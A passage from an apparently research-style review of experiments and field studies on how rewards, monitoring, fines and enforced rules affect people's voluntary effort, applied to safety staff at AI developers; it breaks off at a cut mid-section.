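By the 1990s psychologists had run about a hundred experiments like these, with mixed results. Cameron and Pierce (1994) pooled 96 of them in a meta-analysis and concluded that rewards did little harm. They found that free-choice time fell mainly when people expected a tangible reward simply for taking part, and judged the drop too small to matter much for schools.

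Deci, Koestner and Ryan (1999), in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Experiments Examining the Effects of Extrinsic Rewards*, answered with a larger analysis of 128 studies. They sorted rewards by what people had to do to earn them and expressed each effect on free-choice time in standard deviations:

| Reward given for | Effect on later free-choice time |
|---|---|
| Working on the task | −0.40 |
| Finishing the task | −0.36 |
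| Doing the task well | −0.28 |

An effect of −0.40 means that the average rewarded person later spent less time on the task than about 65 per cent of the unrewarded people did. The effect is moderate, and the groups overlap a great deal. Praise had a positive effect of about a third of a standard deviation.

In *Extrinsic Rewards and Intrinsic Motivation in Education* (2001), Deci and his co-authors called Cameron and Pierce's 1994 analysis seriously flawed. Much of the dispute was about which studies should be averaged together. Cameron and Pierce had combined dull tasks with interesting ones, although nobody expects a reward to reduce interest in a task that people already found dull. Averaging the effects of praise and money also lets a gain from one cancel a loss from the other. The choice of control group mattered as well. A prize for a high score tells people that they did well, so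 it looks more beneficial when the control group hears nothing about its performance than when it hears the same positive feedback without a prize.

Cameron, Banko and Pierce replied in 2001 with an analysis of 145 studies that separated dull tasks from interesting ones. Rewards increased motivation on dull tasks. On interesting tasks, expected tangible rewards reduced it when they were only loosely tied to performance. The three researchers still denied that the harm was pervasive, and found none from rewards tied to specific performance standards. By then both camps agreed that promising people money merely for doing something they enjoy tends to make them do less of it later. Their main disagreement was over rewards for doing it well.

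Cerasoli, Nicklin and Ford (2014) later examined how motivation and incentives relate to performance in a meta-analysis of 183 samples and more than 200,000 people. Intrinsic motivation predicted the quality of people's work better than incentives did, while incentives better predicted its quantity. Most of this evidence is correlational, so the link between intrinsic motivation and performance may arise because people enjoy work they are already good at.

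The reward experiments deal far more with payments than with orders. The most useful evidence on orders comes from a game that economists devised in Zurich.

### Falk and Kosfeld's game

Falk and Kosfeld (2006), in *The Hidden Costs of Control*, paired students anonymously for a single decision. One student, the agent, held 120 units of experimental money, and the other, the principal, held nothing. The experimenters doubled whatever the agent passed on, so 10 units from the agent became 20 for the principal. An agent who wanted to end up equal with the principal would pass on 40, leaving both with 80.

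Before the agent chose, the principal decided whether to force a minimum transfer. The minimum was 5, 10 or 20 units, depending on the group. Each agent wrote down in advance how much to pass on if the principal left the choice free and how much if the principal imposed the minimum. The principal's decision then determined which amount counted. A purely selfish agent would give nothing when free and exactly the minimum when controlled, so a principal who expected selfishness should always impose the minimum.

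Most principals who did so would have lost money by it. Ploner, Schmelz and Ziegelmeyer (2010), in *Hidden Costs of Control*, who obtained the original data and software, give the results for each minimum:

- **Minimum of 5.** Agents passed on 25.1 units on average when free and 12.2 when controlled, and 64 per cent of them gave less under control.
- **Minimum of 10.** The average was 23.0 when free and 17.5 when controlled, and 57 per cent gave less under control.
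- **Minimum of 20.** Control made no significant difference to the average, and about as many agents gave more as gave less.

Principals seem to have anticipated this. Only 26 per cent imposed the minimum of 5 and 29 per cent the minimum of 10, while about half imposed the minimum of 20.

The averages hide opposite reactions to control. With the minimum of 5, the agents who reacted badly would have given 32 units if free but gave only 10 when controlled. The fifth of agents who gave more under control went from about 5 units to 10. Some of this contrast is inevitable, since someone who would give nothing when free cannot give less under control. But the losses still came from the people who had been willing to give the most.

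The effect of control on each agent divides into two parts:

controlled − free = max(minimum − free, 0) + [controlled − max(minimum, free)]

The term before the plus sign is the disciplining effect, which raises anyone below the minimum up to it. The bracket is the agent's own reaction, which economists call a hidden cost of control when it is negative. If the minimum is 5, an agent who would freely give nothing but gives 5 under control contributes a disciplining effect of 5 and no hidden cost. An agent who would freely give 30 but gives 10 under control contributes no disciplining effect and a hidden cost of 20.

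Most of the agents who reacted badly said they saw control as a sign of distrust or a limit on their freedom to choose. Falk and Kosfeld ran another version of the game that helps separate these reasons. The minimum of 10 applied automatically, so no principal had chosen it, and the negative effect disappeared. Agents' choices were just as limited as before, but no principal had shown distrust by limiting them. This favours the explanation that people infer something unwelcome from a rule. The test is imperfect, though, because agents in the automatic version never had the option of an unrestricted choice, so nobody could take it away.

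In another version, principals could also offer a wage. Agents usually transferred more when the wage was higher, but this effect was weaker when the principal also imposed a minimum.

### The repetitions

Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner (2011), in *Hidden costs of control*, ran four repetitions of the games with minimums of 5 and 10, using a total of 476 students and almost the same instructions and software as the original. Their 2010 paper describes three of the repetitions in detail, which took place in Jena, Germany, and Trento, Italy, along with a version in which everyone received a flat fee whatever they chose. The averages below are in units. The last two columns, calculated from the shares and averages in the 2010 paper, split the total effect of control between agents who gave more when controlled and agents who gave less.

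| Sample | Minimum | Average when free | Average when controlled | Added by agents who gave more | Lost from agents who gave less |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falk and Kosfeld, Zurich | 5 | 25.1 | 12.2 | 1.1 | 14.0 |
| Falk and Kosfeld, Zurich | 10 | 23.0 | 17.5 | 2.3 | 7.7 |
| Jena, mixed subjects | 5 | 16.7 | 13.8 | 1.2 | 4.0 |
| Jena, mixed subjects | 10 | 13.8 | 14.7 | 5.4 | 4.6 |
| Trento, mostly business and economics | 5 | 11.2 | 12.1 | 3.7 | 2.8 |
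| Trento, mostly business and economics | 10 | 9.5 | 12.5 | 5.4 | 2.4 |
| Jena, mostly business and economics | 5 | 20.5 | 15.5 | 1.2 | 6.2 |
| Jena, mostly business and economics | 10 | 16.0 | 13.8 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Jena, flat fee | 5 | 21.4 | 16.8 | 1.7 | 6.3 |
| Jena, flat fee | 10 | 27.8 | 20.6 | 2.3 | 9.5 |

With real money at stake, control significantly reduced the average transfer in only one of the six repeated games in the table, the Jena economists' game with a minimum of 5. In Trento, the minimum of 10 significantly increased the average transfer. Hidden costs were significant in both Jena samples but not in Trento, although excluding a student who apparently made a typing error makes them significant in the Trento game with the minimum of 5. Ziegelmeyer and colleagues conclude from all four repetitions that hidden costs exist but are usually too small to cancel the gain from control.

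Other replications found results similar to those from Jena. In *The Hidden Costs of Control*, Ploner and Ziegelmeyer (2007) had already found that the hidden costs did not outweigh the benefits with a minimum of 10, but this is not independent confirmation because both researchers also worked on the Jena study. Separate 2007 replications by Hagemann and by Schnedler and Vadovic were also closer to the Jena results than to the Zurich ones. FORRT's public atlas of replications has an entry titled *The Hidden Costs of Control*, which lists only the study by Ziegelmeyer and colleagues and records its outcome as mixed. The entry includes nothing from 2024 to 2026, so the case for a large effect still rests mainly on the original Zurich sample.

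Nobody has explained why Zurich was different. Referees suggested that students in Jena, in formerly communist East Germany, might mind authority less, but students in Trento minded control even less. People around Zurich report unusually high trust in others and freedom in their lives, which might make control more insulting there, but these measures don't explain the difference between Jena and Trento. Ploner and colleagues attribute the original result to the particular students who took part, but they could not obtain the details needed to check.

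Even a small loss of voluntary work can matter if that work is worth more than required work. In the mixed Jena sample with a minimum of 10, control gained 5.4 units from some agents and lost 4.6 from others. If each unit lost had been worth more than about 1.2 times each unit gained, the principal would have done better without control. The comparison with safety work is loose, because agents in the game could give only one kind of effort.

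### Why people report more aversion than they show

After the game, the Jena and Trento students read about five imaginary workplaces and rated how motivated they would feel in each. Some read versions in which the employer trusted the employee, and others read versions in which the employer controlled the employee or used explicit incentives. Falk and Kosfeld had given the same questionnaire to 403 people and found lower motivation under control in every workplace. The 1,820 answers in the repetitions showed the same pattern. Even the Trento students, who had just passed on more money when controlled, reported significantly lower motivation under the controlling employer in four of the five workplaces.

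Ploner and colleagues suspected that people object to control more when their answers cost them nothing. They tested this with another 228 students in Jena, who played the same game for a flat fee of ten euros. Control significantly reduced the average transfer at both minimums. The share of agents whose transfer fell by more than the minimum was about twice as high as in the mixed Jena sample that played for money, at 26 per cent compared with 13 for a minimum of 5, and 30 per cent compared with 14 for a minimum of 10.

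When the money is imaginary, it is easier to be generous as well as indignant. In the experiment with a minimum of 10 units, agents who played for money passed on 13.8 units when the minimum was not imposed, while those on a flat fee passed on 27.8. The flat-fee agents therefore had far more room to cut back when it was imposed. People asked about a hypothetical employer may likewise overestimate how much they would do if nobody required it. A safety researcher who says in a survey that she would search harder without the checklist could be right about how the checklist makes her feel but wrong about how hard she would search without it.

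The questionnaire may also have measured motivation while the game measured behavior, and a rule can make people less motivated while getting them to do more. Reward experiments show the opposite gap, with self-reported interest falling less than the time people choose to spend on a task. However, those participants were describing an activity they had just tried, while people answering the questionnaire were imagining a job. Surveys of AI staff are therefore poor evidence of how much a rule reduces safety work. They are more useful for comparing rules, such as when the same people object much more to one requirement than to another, because exaggeration should affect both answers.

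The flat-fee game is still useful evidence, even though the students' choices did not affect their pay. Ploner and colleagues suggest that people paid for each choice see the exchange as a market, whereas people paid a flat fee see it more as a favour, and that control makes people less willing to do favours. AI researchers mostly earn salaries and lose no pay for an hour spent on a hunch, so in that respect they resemble the flat-fee students more than the ones who kept every unit they did not pass on.

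### Legitimate rules and close relationships

Schnedler and Vadovic (2011), in *Legitimacy of Control*, asked whether people object less to being controlled when they think the controller has a right to do it. They expected this if a required minimum did not single out one agent, or if it protected something the principal already owned. In their experiments, agents reacted less negatively to the minimum in both cases. Their explanation is that agents try to live up to what the principal expects, and that a minimum aimed at one person signals low expectations of that person.

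This fits Bénabou and Tirole's expectation that rules covering everyone do less damage. Safety requirements may also seem more legitimate because most staff can see that these rules protect people outside the company.

The effect of control also depends on the relationship between the principal and the agent. Dickinson and Villeval (2008) had agents do a real task while a principal chose how closely to monitor them. Monitoring generally increased effort, as standard economic theory predicts. Past a certain intensity it began to crowd out effort, but mainly when the principal and the agent had some personal contact. Riener and Wiederhold (2016) had some pairs play a coordination game first. Agents with this shared experience worked harder overall than other agents, but reduced their effort more when the principal controlled them. Schmelz and Ziegelmeyer (2020) found that control worked better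 online, where the players are more remote from each other, than in the laboratory.

Standard laboratory games, with anonymous partners who never meet again, may therefore understate what happens when a safety researcher's own team lead starts checking her work. They probably better predict her reaction to a policy written by people she has never met. This evidence suggests that close supervision of particular people by colleagues they know well would do the most harm, and a general rule from a distant office would do the least. This fits slightly awkwardly with the recommendation of warm relationships at work in self-determination theory. Warmth still helped in Riener and Wiederhold's experiment, where the agents with shared experience outperformed the others even under control.

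### The wider pattern

In *Economic Incentives and Social Preferences*, Bowles and Polanía-Reyes (2012) reviewed fifty experiments in which incentives might change people's willingness to help others, many of them games about contributing to a common fund. Crowding out was common, and crowding in occurred less often. Some crowding out can occur even when an incentive raises contributions, if people who cared only about money would have raised theirs by more.

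They also separate categorical crowding out, which comes from the mere presence of an incentive, from marginal crowding out, which grows with the incentive's size. If the harm is categorical, a weak rule is the worst choice, because it loses as much goodwill as a strict one and achieves less. The repeated control games look more like the categorical case. In all three samples that played for money, the loss from agents who disliked control was roughly the same with a minimum of 5 as with a minimum of 10, while the gain from the others rose with the minimum. Different people played at each level and the samples were small, so this is only suggestive, but it counts against the idea that a light, mostly symbolic requirement is a harmless compromise.

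### Small stakes, strangers and few moral purposes

Agents in the first Jena repetition earned about 10.50 euros from the game and principals about 3, plus a 2.50 show-up fee, for a session of around 40 minutes. A safety researcher deciding whether to report a worrying result may put a release, a promotion or a friendship at risk. Larger stakes could make her less willing to act on annoyance at a rule. They could also make signs of distrust hurt more, because an employer's opinion of her has consequences that a stranger's does not.

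Most of these participants also made only one decision, so they could not get used to a rule, grow tired of it, or learn whether the controller ever acted on what they did. Ploner and colleagues call for experiments with repeated play, and think that inexperience explains part of the variation between samples. Staff who work under a framework for years have many chances to revise their first impression of it in either direction.

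The largest gap concerns what people are working for. Passing money to another student is kind, but few would think of it as preventing harm. An experiment by Eckel, Grossman and Johnston (2005) comes somewhat closer. Participants each had $20 to divide with a charity, and the experimenters took either $2 or $5 of it as a compulsory donation. After adjusting for the compulsory amounts, the researchers found that donations were slightly higher when the compulsory donation was $2. The difference was small, and a person who has already given $5 may stop there because she feels the charity needs less from her, even if she cares as much as before. A safety team could likewise stop after completing a long list of required tests without caring any less about safety.

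Deci, Eghrari and colleagues tested their ideas about internalisation on a task closer to reading transcripts. Students had the very dull job of watching a screen and pressing a key whenever a light appeared. The researchers varied whether students received a reason for the task, sympathy about the boredom, and instructions that implied a choice. Students who received at least two of the three spent more time on the task when left alone, and those who continued were the ones who said they valued it. Among students who received less support, those who continued tended not to value it, as if they were acting from guilt. The students had no commitment to the task before they arrived, so the experiment is better evidence of how people adopt a reason for doing something than of how they might lose one they already have.

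Many AI safety researchers, by contrast, are already strongly committed to safety when they take the job. They may react like the agents in Zurich who would have given 32 units freely but withheld most of that when controlled, or their commitment may be much harder to weaken than brief generosity towards an anonymous student.

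## Field experiments on monitoring, fines and inspections

The students in the control games knew they were in an experiment, and most of them made a single decision. Field experiments impose rules on people doing ordinary jobs or errands, often without telling them they are being studied, and some follow those people for months. None has taken place at an AI developer. The most useful ones for safety work measure both the part of a job that someone checks and a part that no one checks.

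### Late parents in Haifa

In *A Fine is a Price* (2000), Gneezy and Rustichini studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, between January and June 1998. The centres closed at four o'clock, and a teacher had to stay with any child whose parents were late. The parents' contract did not mention lateness. For the first four weeks, the economists only recorded how often parents came late. Six randomly chosen centres then posted notice of a fine of 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child for a delay of ten minutes or more. Parents paid it with their monthly bill, and the money went to the owner, not to the teacher who had stayed. After twelve weeks the centres dropped the fine without explanation, and the economists kept recording late pickups for another four weeks.

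The paper's weekly counts give these averages:

| Period | Late arrivals per week, centres with the fine | Late arrivals per week, centres without it |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks 1–4, before the fine | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| Weeks 5–8, fine in force | 12.3 | 9.1 |
| Weeks 9–16, fine in force | 18.5 | 9.3 |
| Weeks 17–20, fine removed | 18.7 | 8.3 |

Each centre had about 34 children. The share of pickups that were late rose from roughly one in 20 to one in nine and stayed there after the fine ended.

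Gneezy and Rustichini offer two main explanations. The first is that parents hadn't known what the centre might do to a family that was always late, and it might have expelled the child. When the centre imposed only a small fine, they concluded that nothing worse would happen, and they still believed this after the fine ended. This explanation doesn't require any change in their consciences. The second is that parents had seen the teacher's extra time as a kindness they shouldn't abuse, and the fine turned it into a service they could buy. To explain why lateness stayed high after the fine ended, this account must also assume that people keep treating something as a commodity once it has been for sale.

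Only the second explanation is crowding out. The study counted only late arrivals, so it can't distinguish between the two, and Gneezy and Rustichini accept that they cannot refute either.

Neither explanation transfers easily to a safety researcher, who is not fined for failing to follow up a hunch. Her employer is a closer parallel. The maximum fine for one violation of California's SB 53 is less than 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for any company subject to the fine. Executives who had worried about vaguer and worse consequences might come to regard the fine as a price. Unlike the parents in Haifa, though, they would still have to consider their reputation and other lawsuits.

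### How far to trust the day-care result

The game theorist Ariel Rubinstein doubted that the study happened as described. *Revenge of the Game Theorist* quotes his complaints that nobody had checked the accuracy of the research assistants' records and that he was not allowed to speak to the teachers. In *Freakonomics asks why is there so much fraud in academia* (2024), Nick Brown adds that the economists promised to put Rubinstein in touch with the centres' staff and then lost the list of names. Brown also finds it suspicious that the number of children in each centre never changes over 20 weeks. One reader replied that the paper gives a single enrolment figure for each centre, which does not necessarily mean that attendance was constant.

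Gneezy and Rustichini (2005) tried to answer the criticism in *The Second Day-Care Center Study*. They again used ten centres, six with a 10-shekel fine and four without, this time for 18 weeks. They recorded each family's lateness, and the managers agreed to let Rubinstein telephone them. Lateness again rose in the centres with the fine and stayed constant in the others. After the fine ended, lateness rose a little further in the centres that had charged it. The study exists only as a short draft.

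The family records show that, in the centres with a fine, lateness increased most among families who had already been late most often. This does not fit easily with crowding out. If the fine had mainly weakened parents' consciences, the most punctual families would seem to have had the most to lose, as the most generous students did in Falk and Kosfeld's game. Perhaps many punctual parents had no use for extra time, but the pattern is at least as consistent with habitual latecomers learning how little they risked.

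Another team later described the day-care situation to online workers and asked how they would behave. Respondents said that a fine would make them less likely to be late and that they would return to their old habits when it ended. Their answers showed very little sign of crowding out. Readers of *Freakonomics asks why is there so much fraud in academia* objected that imagining a fine is different from paying one, and that people who answer surveys for money may be unusually sensitive to prices. Hypothetical answers can evidently mislead in either direction, since people in the laboratory studies disliked control more in questionnaires than in paid games, whereas here the questionnaire answers showed less harm than the field experiment did.

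A real fine had the opposite effect in Asnières-sur-Seine, near Paris, which began charging late parents at its 32 after-school centres in January 2013. Deschamps and Pénin (2014), in *La construction d'une sanction*, estimate that late pickups fell from about 159 a month to 96, or by almost 40 per cent. Only 11 centres had kept usable records for 2012, so the earlier figure is an extrapolation. At those 11, the January-to-May total fell from 271 to 157. Lateness rose at three of them, and the average delay fell only from 14 minutes to 13.

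The town had spent a year preparing the scheme with a working group of parents, staff and councillors. Its letters to families stressed the disruption to employees' evenings more than the cost. The fine ranged from €1 to €10 for every 15 minutes of lateness, depending on family income, and the town could exclude a child whose parents kept coming late. Deschamps and Pénin think all of these features helped, but they can't tell from their data which did, because the town introduced them together and had no comparison group. Researchers could therefore cite Asnières to support either consulting staff about safety rules or imposing larger penalties.

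The Haifa result rests on two studies by the same economists, which found that a small, unexplained fine increased lateness and that removing it did not help. The studies are reasonable evidence that a weak penalty can backfire, but we can infer little from them about whether anyone's motives changed.

### A check that workers could easily evade

An experiment on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short jobs for pay, is much closer to the situation of a safety researcher who receives a new set of required tests. In December 2018 and March 2020, economists posed as an ordinary employer and hired 693 American workers, who did not know they were in a study. The job was to extract five pieces of information from each of 20 photographs of lacrosse matches. Workers first marked each photograph as readable or unreadable, and they could skip any they marked unreadable. Only two of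 the 20 photographs were actually unreadable.

Everyone did a first round for a flat dollar, knowing that the employer would approve the work whatever its quality. This round measured how much effort each person made when nobody was checking. In the second round, with 20 new photographs, the economists set a limit for 343 randomly chosen workers. A computer would count the photographs they marked as unreadable, and anyone who marked more than eight would lose the dollar. The other 350 worked under the same terms as before.

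The economists made the limit as weak as they could. A worker who wanted to do nothing could call every photograph readable and type in nonsense, so the limit had very little disciplining effect. A stricter check would have disciplined workers more, which might have hidden any loss of motivation.

Both groups did worse in the second round, perhaps because they were tired or bored. Workers without the limit got 0.8 fewer photographs right than before, and workers with it got 1.5 fewer. The difference is 5.5 per cent of what the workers with the limit would otherwise have produced.

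The same workers wrongly skipped about 0.3 fewer photographs than they would have without the limit. An employer who looked only at skipped photographs, the one thing this employer counted, would have concluded that the limit worked. But every photograph that a worker did not get right was either skipped or filled in wrongly, so these figures imply about one extra wrong entry per worker. Roughly a third of those entries replaced skips, and the rest replaced correct answers.

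#### Who cut back, and on what

The economists measured each person's motivation by the time they had spent on the first round, since workers who finished quickly could go on to another paid job. The limit reduced output by 8.7 per cent among the half who had spent longer and made no significant difference among the rest.

Time is an imperfect measure of conscientiousness, because some people are just slow. Two other measures gave similar but weaker results. Output fell by 9.6 per cent among the 144 workers who had reopened the instructions during the first round, compared with 4.2 per cent among the rest. It fell by 8.9 per cent among the 151 who played or regularly watched lacrosse, compared with 4.7 per cent among the rest. The first difference is borderline statistically significant, and the second could easily be due to chance.

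The economists also sorted the 18 readable photographs by difficulty. The limit reduced correct answers by 20.5 per cent on the hardest third and 8.3 per cent on the middle third, with no significant change on the easiest. The number of correct answers lost per worker was similar on the hardest and middle thirds, at about 0.26 and 0.3. The percentage is larger for the hardest third because, without the limit, workers would have got only about 1.3 of those six photographs right, compared with 3.6 of the middle six. When the economists instead sorted the photographs by how long they took, the slower ones had larger losses in both number and percentage, from 0.16 correct answers (3.0 per cent) on the quickest third to 0.29 (12.7 per cent) on the slowest.

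The employer's loss depends on how much the hard answers are worth. It is 5.5 per cent if all correct answers have equal value, but about 13 per cent if an answer from the hardest third is worth ten times as much as any other. Safety work that no rule requires is more like the hardest photographs than the easiest, so an average over all of a safety team's work could understate the damage.

These breakdowns call for some caution. The economists registered the overall test before both rounds of hiring, but registered the time-based measure and the prediction about difficulty only before the second. The prediction about difficulty came from a pattern they had noticed in the first round. The published percentages combine workers from both rounds, so they rest partly on the data that suggested the prediction.

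#### Less motivation or less time

The experiment is good evidence that workers became less willing to make an effort, as crowding out predicts. Under Holmstrom and Milgrom's multitask model, accuracy could also have fallen because workers moved their effort to the part of the job that the employer counted. That is implausible here, because workers attempted only about 0.3 more photographs out of 20 and could meet the limit without any effort.

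The experiment is weaker evidence about why workers became less careful. They may have felt distrusted, or may also have concluded that this employer cared about the number of unreadable photographs and not much about accuracy. Either belief would make a conscientious worker less careful, but the remedies differ. An employer could correct the second by saying that accuracy matters and showing that somebody uses the results. Researchers given a list of required safety tests might similarly conclude that their managers have little interest in anything else.

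Each round of the job took about seven minutes, and the anonymous employer gave no reason for the limit. Caring whether a lacrosse photograph is coded correctly is a much weaker motive than fearing that a model could help someone make a weapon, and it may be much easier to displace. A developer can also check the quality of a test, not just whether someone ran it. The economists expect that moderately effective checks will usually raise overall performance.

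They also warn that their result comes from adding a check to an existing working relationship, and may not apply to people who join a firm that already has the check. Reactance should also be strongest among staff who were there before the rule, and they make up a smaller share of an AI developer's workforce as the company grows.

### When checks make other work worse

Belot and Schröder (2013), in *The Spillover Effects of Monitoring*, hired 91 students in Germany to identify 780 euro coins by value and country of origin. The students took the coins home in four boxes and agreed a time to return them the next day. Each was to receive €20. One group faced no check. For a second group, the economists would check one box and deduct €1 if it contained more than ten mistakes. For a third, they would also check one box, but deduct €15 if it contained more than two mistakes. Nobody lost money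 for returning the coins late, and the students didn't know that the economists would look for theft.

Students made an average of 10.2 mistakes without a check, 10.0 with the small penalty and 6.9 with the large one. Belot and Schröder conclude that checking improves work only when the penalty is severe. This conclusion is weaker than it looks because the students varied so much. The averages and spreads they report imply that the reduction of 3.3 mistakes is slightly smaller than its standard error. Their statistical test finds a clear effect, but it assumes far less variation between students than there was.

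The result for punctuality is firmer. Students who faced either check were about 35 percentage points more likely to return the coins late. The size of the penalty made almost no difference, as in the repeated control games, where a low minimum reduced goodwill about as much as a higher one. Three students in each group stole coins, so the checks did not affect every kind of bad behaviour. Belot and Schröder suggest that students who resented the check retaliated by returning the coins late because this did them no harm, while stealing would have troubled their consciences.

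More students in the small-penalty group were late than in the unchecked group, but apparently not because they were working harder on the coins. They reported working for 113 minutes on average, compared with 112 for the unchecked group, and made almost as many mistakes. Since they do not appear to have shifted effort from punctuality to accuracy, the multitask model cannot explain their lateness. Such a shift may have contributed to lateness in the large-penalty group, who reported working 12 minutes longer.

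The students took as much trouble over the coins as before but were less considerate towards the people who had hired them, so their lateness is weak evidence about their concern for the work itself. Similarly, a safety researcher who resents her managers could answer their messages slowly and still look hard for dangers, because she knows that strangers would suffer if she didn't.

#### Truck drivers in Liberia

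Golvine de Rochambeau (2017) ran a larger trial with real employers, described in *Monitoring and Intrinsic Motivation*. Liberian trucking managers can't easily tell whether a driver is late because of mud or because he stopped to do private business. De Rochambeau took a sample of 150 trucks and offered the managers of a randomly chosen group free GPS trackers, which the drivers knew about. Average speed rose by 58 per cent among drivers who received one, partly because they took shorter breaks, and neither accidents nor maintenance costs increased.

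Managers nevertheless refused the device for 35 per cent of the trucks, mostly those whose drivers already performed well. De Rochambeau, in *Essays on Development Economics*, reports that managers fitted it to the trucks of the drivers they trusted least. This seems to have been wise, because drivers who had been fast and obedient at the start gained little or no speed from the device. They also became less likely to follow the firm's rules, such as the ban on unauthorised passengers, and took worse care of their trucks. They reported lower job satisfaction and worse relations with their managers.

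These results are hard to explain as a shift of effort. The best drivers hardly sped up, so the device had not drawn much effort away from looking after the truck. Their lower job satisfaction also suggests that their feelings changed, which the multitask model does not predict. The evidence is limited, though, because the figures for speed and breaks come from interviews with drivers and managers, and the finding about good drivers comes from comparing subgroups within a modest sample.

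Managers in Liberia could exempt the drivers they trusted. An AI developer mostly can't exempt trusted staff, because its safety framework applies to a model no matter who tests it, and outsiders would have little confidence in a test that some staff could skip. But it could exempt some of their work, by checking only the tests that its release decisions depend on and asking for no record of what researchers do with the rest of their time.

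### Checks that helped or did no harm

Several field experiments looked for hidden harms from such controls and found few or none. For *Monitoring Motivation and Management*, Daniel Nagin, James Rebitzer and two colleagues varied how often an American telemarketing company checked its employees' calls. Neither the callers nor their immediate managers knew about the experiment. A significant fraction of callers cheated more when checks became rarer, while a substantial proportion didn't change their behaviour.

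The difference was related to what callers thought of their employer. The economists collected 156 responses to a survey with statements such as "The company cares about me". According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Rational Cheaters vs. Intrinsic Motivators*, callers whose attitude was below the median logged 79 per cent more bad calls. These attitudes were not randomly assigned, so cheating may have worsened callers' opinion of the company, rather than a poor opinion leading them to cheat.

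If checks had been suppressing the motivation of the callers who didn't react, fewer checks should have improved their work, and there was no sign of this. The checks may have done them no harm, or the harm may have persisted after the checks were reduced, as lateness in Haifa persisted after the fine was removed. Cutting back an existing check is therefore a poor test of whether introducing it did damage.

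Boly (2010), in *On the incentive effects of monitoring*, suspected that many laboratory tasks were too dull for people to have any motivation to lose. He chose a task that participants were more likely to care about and ran the experiment in a Montreal laboratory and in Ouagadougou, Burkina Faso, where participants did not know it was an experiment. Two forms of monitoring significantly increased effort in both places, with no significant difference between them. Higher pay had no effect. These results count against the view that monitoring generally backfires on people who care about a task. However, Boly measured effort only on the monitored task, so the results do not show how monitoring would have affected other work.

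*Is There a Hidden Cost of Control in Naturally Occurring Markets?*, by Landry, Lange and colleagues, also found little support for hidden costs in data from nearly 3,000 households. The study tested whether the laboratory findings hold in an ordinary labour market by comparing unconditional gifts to workers with rewards that depended on what they did. Workers responded somewhat to generosity, but they worked hardest for the conditional rewards. This is serious evidence against the laboratory findings, but it concerns rewards, which most safety requirements do not offer. Greater effort also does not show that the workers' own motives stayed the same.

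#### Letting workers see the checking

An experiment in rural central Kenya produced the result most favourable to safety frameworks, because it found an improvement in work that the employer did not directly pay for. According to the AEA RCT Registry, 113 people reported on the condition of grazing land over 149 days. The employer hired local herders because few others knew the land well enough to classify it. The herders worked far from any supervisor.

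Jensen, Lyons and colleagues (2020), in *Conspicuous Monitoring and Remote Work*, made the monitors' activity more visible to these workers without changing the workers' contracts or the technology for checking reports. Performance improved on parts of the job that carried no direct payment. The multitask model predicts this only where tasks with and without direct payment complement each other.

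The improvement has at least two possible explanations. Workers may have become more cautious because they knew somebody was paying attention and couldn't be sure what else that person would notice. Or they may have taken more care because they could see that somebody used their reports. The first is a disciplining effect that spread beyond what the employer paid for, and the second is close to crowding in. Jensen and colleagues favour the simpler conclusion that visible monitoring matters when managers and workers are in different places. Under either explanation, a reviewer who responds to a safety researcher's report might improve the researcher's other work as well as the tests in the report, while a template that nobody reads probably wouldn't.

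Explaining a change also seems to matter. In *The Effects of Digital Surveillance and Managerial Clarity on Performance*, Kala and Lyons ran a randomised trial in an online labour market, varying whether the employer monitored workers through software and whether it cited their earlier productivity as the reason for its decision. Surveillance had no significant effect on average. Workers produced significantly less when the employer didn't give this reason, whether it was introducing surveillance or removing it. Some of the harm that people attribute to control may therefore come from leaving changes unexplained. Neither the Haifa centres nor the employer in the lacrosse experiment gave much of a reason for the new rule, whereas Asnières explained its fine at length.

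This would be encouraging for AI developers, which publish long arguments for their frameworks. But a researcher can read a published argument for testing models in general and still not know why she must run a particular test for the fourth time this year. Who gives the reason also matters. Kala and Lyons varied what an employer told its own workers. At an AI developer, the legal department may be less persuasive to a safety researcher than a colleague who has found something with the test.

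### Inspections and injuries

Society may need safety rules even if they make staff care less, provided the rules prevent enough harm. The best field evidence for this comes from factories and other dangerous workplaces. California's workplace safety regulator chose some of the sites it inspected at random. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these sites with 409 similar ones that had been eligible but not chosen. Relative to the others, the inspected sites' injury rates fell by 9.4 per cent and the cost of their injuries fell by 26 per cent.

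Levine (2012) told Congress that the study had found no effect of such inspections on employment, wages, sales or credit ratings, though critics say that they damage businesses. He estimated that they save employers billions of dollars a year, not counting the wages that injured workers would have lost.

The study did not measure motives. Managers may have fixed hazards only to avoid a penalty, or the inspector may have made them take safety more seriously. Some employees may have become less watchful because they thought the inspector had dealt with the danger. But total injuries fell, including those from causes that no inspector looked at, so any loss of vigilance was too small to cancel the benefit. Most of the monitoring trials measured only mistakes, effort or lateness, so they don't show whether the final result was better or worse.

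The study is also a good match for how AI safety laws work. An outside authority inspected the employer and could penalise it, and the employer then decided what to ask of its staff. SB 53 likewise puts the duty on the developer. A researcher there might notice the law only through a better budget for testing or a manager who listens sooner.

The dangers in workplaces and AI development are less alike. Safety inspectors look for hazards that earlier accidents have taught them to recognise, such as an unguarded blade, and an employer can often remove these without anyone on the site becoming more curious. Many required AI tests also look for dangers that somebody has already described, and for those, enforcement could work much as it did in California. Inspectors can do far less about a danger nobody has described yet. A regulator would also struggle to repeat the Californian comparison for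 AI, because there are only a handful of frontier developers to choose between and the worst harms their frameworks address are too rare for anyone to count.

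## Surveys of people asked to follow enforced rules

Most people in the field experiments had little reason to care about the rule's purpose, but staff at AI developers often accept a safety rule's purpose before the rule exists. It therefore matters how people react when something they would do willingly becomes compulsory. Surveys can collect answers to that question from thousands of people. Surveys of industrial workers also cover safety effort that no rule requires.

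### Ten behaviours, voluntary or enforced

*An empirically based dynamic approach to sustainable climate policy design* (Schmelz and Bowles, 2026) reports a survey of 3,306 Germans in April 2022, with quotas for age, gender, education and region. Respondents answered questions about five ways to reduce carbon emissions: heating the living room to no more than 21°C, eating less meat, keeping cars out of city centres, giving up short-haul flights and avoiding products with a large carbon footprint. About three-fifths of them also answered questions about five Covid measures: using a tracing app, getting vaccinated, limiting contacts, limiting travel and wearing a mask.

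Respondents rated each behaviour twice on a scale from 0 (not agree at all) to 4 (fully agree), once imagining that the government strongly recommended it but left it voluntary, and once imagining that the government required it and checked compliance. Agreement meant being comfortable with doing it themselves, which differs from supporting the policy or intending to obey it. For example, a driver can comply with a car ban and still resent it.

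Control aversion is the difference between the two ratings:

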